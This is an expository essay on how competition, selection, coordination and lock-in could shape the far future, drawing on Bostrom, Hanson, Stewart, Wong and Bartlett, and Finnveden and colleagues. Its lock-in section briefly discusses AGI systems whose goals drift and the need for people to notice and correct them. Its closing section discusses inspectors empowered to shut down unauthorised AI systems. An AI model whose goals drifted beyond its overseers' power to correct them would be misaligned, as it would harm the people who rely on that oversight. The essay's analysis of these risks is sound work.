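Suppose a group accounts for 1 per cent of the world economy and grows by 3 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 2 per cent. After t years, the ratio of the group's economy to the rest is:

(1/99) × (1.03/1.02)^t

| Years | Group's share of the world economy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.6% |
| 200 | 6.6% |
| 300 | 16% |
| 400 | 33% |
| 500 | 57% |
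| 1,000 | 99.4% |

The group passes half after about 471 years. Hardly anyone would notice for the first century, and the change requires no conquest, because everyone else keeps getting richer throughout.

The calculation assumes that the gap in growth rates lasts, that the group keeps its character, that wealth does not pass between the group and outsiders, and that nobody interferes. Each of these assumptions could easily fail. If 1 per cent of the group's wealth passed to outsiders every year, perhaps because some of its children left, its wealth would grow by only 1.97 per cent a year and never catch up. If circumstances favoured the group in one century and its rivals in the next, it would make no lasting progress. Rivals might also copy whatever makes the group grow faster, in which case the group would lose its advantage but the practice would become dominant even sooner.

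Continued growth is the least realistic assumption. At these rates the world economy would be about 69 billion times larger after 1,000 years, which no planet could support. Once the economy stopped growing, the group could increase its share only if others shrank, and the others would have much more reason to resist.

A government could stop the process with a levy of just under 1 per cent a year on the group's wealth, which would cancel the group's advantage. The government would not need to control the rest of the group's life. The levy would have to last as long as the advantage did, because selection would resume as soon as the levy lapsed.

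Small differences in growth that look harmless over a lifetime can matter over longer periods. If two states start with economies of the same size, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by only 9.9 per cent because it supports its citizens, the slower one is still close behind after fifty years. If both could somehow continue at those rates for 5,000 years, the faster-growing economy would be about 94 times as large as the other.

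Speed also depends on the length of a generation. If the same advantage of about 1 per cent applied to each generation instead of each year, a variant would take 471 generations to go from 1 per cent to half. That is about 12,000 years for people, at 25 years a generation, and about nine years for software that produced a new generation every week.

### Value erosion

Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the danger that competition could make the future much worse than it might have been. Assadi argues that drifting into a merely good future could still be a catastrophe if the best possible future is many times better.

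In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom describes how competition might eliminate much of what people value. He rejects the assumption that evolution will keep producing valuable things because it has done so before. He imagines a world of minds that run as software and can be copied and edited. Some enjoy music, humour, love and conversation, while others devote all their resources to working and making more copies of themselves. If the pleasures use resources and bring no competitive advantage, the minds without them will multiply faster. In a bleaker version, minds hand over one mental function after another to specialised programs, until no conscious beings remain in an economy that still does enormously complicated work.

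Bostrom considers whether art and play might survive as displays of ability, as the peacock's tail has. He doubts this would last, because an artificial mind could prove its ability using fewer resources, for example by letting others test it. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, could reliably prevent the loss. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship.

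His argument depends on how much the valued traits hold a group back in competition. Friendship helps people work together, so a group without it might do worse. Nobody knows whether consciousness is useful to a mind or whether efficient software would have it anyway. Pleasures that use very few resources could also last a long time. If giving up music raised a group's growth from 2.99 to 3 per cent a year, the group would need about 47,000 years to go from 1 per cent of the economy to half. Value erosion is therefore most likely when beings reproduce quickly and the valued traits use many resources without helping them compete.

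### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson worries that selection on human culture has become too weak. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car, which leaves the road if the driver steers too slowly for its speed and the bends ahead. Cultures stay on the road when they are many and varied, when failing ones disappear, and when neither circumstances nor norms change too fast.

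Hanson argues that three hundred years ago, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures changed slowly and faced war, famine and disease. Neighbours soon replaced any culture that adopted ruinous customs. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones, and then largely into a single culture among the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die, and activists change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. He thinks norms are therefore drifting in harmful directions, except in technology and business practice, where individuals and firms can still experiment and fail.

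Hanson's main evidence is falling birth rates. The average woman had about five children in the early 1960s and has just over two today, in a period of unusual health and wealth. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, Hanson accepts that particular causes such as contraception, pensions and long education may explain the fall, but argues that stronger selection would have corrected it sooner. He asked five language models how much longer such a correction would take now than in the past, and took a middle estimate of about 5.5 times, so one that once took 50 years would now take 275. The estimate is very weak evidence, because the models had no measurements to work from and had probably learned from many of the same texts.

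One reader objected that selection is still working, because some groups have many children. Hanson also expects selection to favour such groups. The Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews) together number roughly 2.5 million and have been doubling about every twenty years. At that rate, they would equal a static population of eight billion others in about 230 years. Hanson predicts that they would then become rich and peaceful, merge into another world culture, and start drifting too. But few groups have kept up such growth for ten generations, and theirs may slow as people leave, farmland becomes expensive, and a way of life that suits a small minority may not suit a majority.

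Even if Hanson is right about which cultures survive, that does not mean people should want them. A culture could be well adapted because it forbids women to refuse marriage. Hanson answers that a lineage has to survive before it can achieve anything else. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* questions his appeal to an outside view of culture. It argues that people fear losing their culture because they value what it preserves, and that they value those things as members of that culture.

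Bostrom and Hanson would therefore judge the same development very differently. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes people will let capitalism run much of the AI world, because competition there might be strong enough to end the drift. Bostrom sees unrestrained competition between digital minds as the danger. Hanson thinks people could block his solution either by loving AI systems enough to protect them from the market or by hating them too much. In *The end of culture*, he also suggests markets that estimate how well small groups will survive, to guide the people who govern those groups. Such a market could help a group that wants to last, but it wouldn't show whether the survivors would have good lives.

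### Three ways to avoid an unchosen future

Assadi thinks any of three conditions could allow people to choose their future. A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but lead to a future people do not want. Separate states could do the same through strong coordination. If defence became much easier than attack, a society could ignore its rivals.

A world government could form voluntarily, as states gave more power to shared institutions, or through conquest by a country whose economy or weapons had moved far ahead. Its advantage is that it could enforce its decisions, but no government has ever ruled the whole world. It would also have to last, because even a million years is only a small part of the time that remains before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

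People can coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. They enforced the system themselves. States find coordination harder because they often cannot show what they have without weakening themselves. The United States cannot easily prove that its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack without revealing information that would help an attacker. Cryptographic methods might one day let a state prove such a claim without giving away anything else.

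Governments also find it hard to bind their successors. One proposal is to make each party to a treaty deposit money that it loses if it is caught cheating. Suppose a state would gain $10 billion by cheating and has deposited $15 billion. Cheating then pays on average unless the chance of detection is above two thirds. No deposit would be large enough if cheating let a state dominate everyone else.

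Rivals might instead build machines together to enforce their agreements, but they would have to trust the software. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write a harmless-looking program for checking whether objects were nuclear warheads. The winner's program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a state could have used it to claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

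Assadi suggests the Andaman Islanders as an example of defensive advantage, because farming peoples could not reach the islands until they had suitable ships. Distance no longer protects the islanders. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island still live by hunting and gathering, but they now depend on the restraint of a much stronger power, the Indian government, which forbids visits. Distance might offer protection again in space, because the expansion of the universe will make distant groups of galaxies unreachable from one another, although this will take tens of billions of years.

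Assadi multiplies probabilities to find the lowest chance that a person could consistently give to an evolutionary future. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of no world government, a 60 per cent chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 70 per cent chance of no strong defensive advantage if there is neither. Multiplying these gives a minimum of 21 per cent. To get below 1 per cent with three equal probabilities, they would have to put each below about 22 per cent.

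This is a lower bound only if competition would certainly produce an unchosen future whenever all three conditions were absent. But the fastest-growing societies could be ones that most people like, or competitive advantages could keep changing before any society took over. If she gives such outcomes an even chance, her estimate falls to 10.5 per cent. It should fall further to account for the chance that humanity dies out or loses power to AI first. The calculation is still useful because it shows how confident a person needs to be to dismiss the possibility of an unchosen future.

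### Cooperation on larger scales

The evolutionary theorist John Stewart sees a trend in the history of life towards cooperation on ever larger scales. Molecules joined to form cells, cells joined to form animals, and people formed villages and then states. In *Evolution's Arrow* (2000), he argues that groups have repeatedly secured the gains from cooperation through "managers", whose power over the rest of the group lets them reward members that contribute and restrain those that do not. Examples are the genes in a cell and the government of a society.

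Stewart expects the trend to continue to a global society and beyond. In "The Meaning of Life in a Developing Universe", in Vidal's *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009), he argues that evolution reaches this stage on its own but goes further only if intelligent beings decide to advance it, so the trend is not guaranteed to continue. Competition between states could reward rulers who made their subjects cooperate, but it would help less with the last step because a world government would have no rivals to punish it for governing badly.

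In *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) consider competition between groups a serious obstacle to protecting the environment. In their account, groups that exploited nature more intensively grew larger and displaced others. Rules for managing a resource usually came after the societies that needed them, as national pollution laws came after nations. Selection could produce rules for managing a whole planet if many global societies, each with its own planet, competed over a long period. But people have only one planet, and the groups competing on it gain by taking more from it.

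Waring and colleagues describe two paths for civilisation. On path A, societies extend their cooperation until they can manage shared problems such as climate change. On path B, competition for resources makes societies more aggressive, leading to more conflict and perhaps eventually to extinction. They think selection favours path B, though they say there is not yet enough evidence to judge how realistic it is.

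Their evidence includes a strong correlation between countries' carbon emissions per person and their level of human development. This is consistent with selection favouring higher emissions, but it could also simply mean that rich people use more energy. Britain has roughly halved the emissions it produces at home since 1990 while becoming richer. The comparison of companies with countries is more persuasive. There are about 300 million companies, which last less than twenty years on average, and about 200 countries, which last about 250 years. In 1,000 years there could be more than fifty generations of companies but only four of countries, so business practices may evolve much faster than the laws that restrain them.

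The obstacle is smaller for any single problem than for human cooperation as a whole. Waring and colleagues accept that solving climate change needs much less cooperation than merging humanity into one organism, and that their models leave out foresight. The trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol show that foresight can produce global rules without selection among planets.

In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) imagine a future without central authority. People, machines and organisations with very different outlooks would form temporary coalitions, much as programmers do on open-source projects. Technology would provide so much that nobody would have to compete to survive.

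Abundance could make a world without a central authority possible for a while, but population growth could use up the surplus. If resources became 1,000 times more plentiful, a population growing by 1 per cent a year would return to the old level of resources per head in about 700 years. Software that doubled in number every year would do so in ten. To last, such a world would therefore need some limit on reproduction that everyone respected.

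### Burnout and deliberate levelling-off

Growth might also end by itself. Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett proposed this in "Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening" (2022) as a possible explanation for why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. They start from research showing that doubling a city's population more than doubles outputs such as total wages and patents. Growth of this kind accelerates until the city runs short of something. An innovation can postpone the crisis, but growth then resumes and the next crisis arrives sooner.

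Suppose a civilisation has 100 years to find its first great innovation, and each later one must come in three quarters of the time allowed for the one before. It would have less than six years to find the eleventh, and within 400 years it would need infinitely many innovations. Wong and Bartlett argue that a civilisation that has become like a single global city will eventually fail to innovate in time and collapse, which they call burnout, or it could notice the danger and give up unlimited growth for stability. In either case, distant astronomers would have trouble detecting the civilisation.

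Comparing large and small cities does not show how one city changes as it grows, let alone how a planet does. Human population growth slowed because people had fewer children, without a global collapse. The lack of signals from other civilisations is weak evidence that civilisations tend to collapse, because intelligent life may simply be rare. Shrinking intervals between crises would still be a warning if anyone could measure them.

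A deliberate levelling-off of growth also has to survive competition. If 99 per cent of the world economy stopped growing and the other 1 per cent continued to grow by 1 per cent a year, the growing part would be as large as the rest after about 460 years. As with any other chosen future, a civilisation could stay level only if nearly everyone accepted the limit or the majority could restrain those who did not.

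### Lock-in

Values have always changed partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can do, could remove this source of change. Such systems could store a detailed account of a set of values, interpret it in new situations and enforce it. If most of the world's economic and military power supported an institution built from these systems, the institution could pursue those values for millions of years or more.

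Copying explains how information could last so long. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and a machine restores all the copies to the majority version every year. A single copy would last about 100 years on average. With five copies, a majority would become corrupted about once in 100,000 years, and with eleven, about once in two billion years.

These figures assume that the copies fail independently, but a flaw in software they all used could corrupt every copy on the same day. Preserving the text of a rule also does not settle what it means. American judges, for example, disagree about the meaning of a constitution they can all read. Assadi mentions that people could reset AGI systems to an earlier state if their goals drifted, which would let the original version interpret its own rules. But somebody would have to notice the drift and still have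 the power to correct it.

Lock-in also requires AI that reliably does what its makers intend. Developers had not achieved this by late 2026, as the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra showed. An institution built from unreliable systems might lock in something nobody wanted, or it might fail.

Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he admits that lock-in is one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". It may well be physically and technically possible for a society to remain stable for billions of years, but that does not mean any group will manage to create one.

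Definitions of lock-in also differ. Under the broad definition in *What is lock in*, any property of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. The paper also describes a narrower definition from Riedel, under which values are locked in if there is an AGI singleton whose values do not change. The broad definition might include good outcomes, such as the eradication of smallpox.

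Beliefs could also become harder to change even if no central authority enforced them. In "The Lock-in Hypothesis" (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues argue that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write. They found lasting falls in the diversity of ideas in people's conversations with chatbots after new versions of GPT came out. This fits their hypothesis, but changes in who used the chatbots or what they used them for could have had a similar effect. People could break this feedback loop much more easily than they could overthrow an AGI singleton.

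### The paths compared

A civilisation could follow several of these paths in turn. For example, escalating conflict could end in a conquest that leads to lock-in, and a failed attempt at levelling-off could give way to an evolutionary future.

| Path | What drives it | Role of AI | What would avert or secure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary future | Competition that nobody can stop | Digital minds could make selection much faster | World government, strong coordination or strong defences would avert it |
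| Cultural drift | Weak selection on norms that change quickly | Competition between AI systems might restore selection | More varied cultures, or norms chosen with survival in mind, might avert it |
| Cooperation on larger scales | Gains from cooperation | AI could help negotiate agreements and check compliance | Enforceable rules would help secure it |
| Escalating conflict | Competition for shared resources | AI could improve weapons and speed up extraction | Treaties that make restraint pay could avert it |
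| Many outlooks without a central authority | Abundance and voluntary coalitions | AI could supply the abundance | Limits on reproduction and protection from attack would secure it |
| Burnout | Growth that creates crises faster than people can solve them | AI could speed up both growth and innovation | Slower growth or faster innovation could avert it |
| Deliberate levelling-off | A decision to put stability before growth | AI could help manage resources | Near-universal agreement, or power over those who refuse, would secure it |
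| Lock-in | An institution with lasting power and fixed goals | AI could preserve the goals and enforce them | Dispersed power and reversible decisions would avert it |

### An authority strong enough to end competition

An authority that could stop competition everywhere could also stop people from correcting its mistakes. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argued that a global totalitarian state might be unusually stable. Its rulers would see no better society abroad, and their economy could stagnate without falling behind anyone else's. Hanson raises the milder possibility that a world government would slowly decay because nothing competed with it.

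Even well-meaning founders could entrench serious errors. Slavery was legal across most of the world in 1750, and if the governments of the time had been able to fix their values permanently, slavery might still be legal. Founders could try to preserve a procedure for changing values instead of the values themselves, but the procedure would have to be hard for anyone to seize control of and easy enough for people to use.

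The danger of delaying a permanent world authority depends on how fast selection works. If it takes centuries, as in the growth-rate example, values would erode gradually and later generations could still act, so people would lose little by waiting until they better understand what they want and how to limit power. If digital minds produced a new generation every week, people might have only a few years to act. The case for a strong authority is therefore much weaker for slow competition between human societies than for competition between AI systems that reproduce freely.

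Governments may be able to restrain the fast kind of competition without ending the slow kind. They could agree to limit how quickly AI systems reproduce and change, and leave countries free to differ about religion, work, family life and most technology. A country that made a bad choice could then learn from its neighbours. Enforcing even this limit would require inspectors with access to large computers everywhere, who could abuse that access. Their powers would be easier to restrict than a world government's if they could shut down an unauthorised system but could not command an army, levy taxes or decide what people may say.
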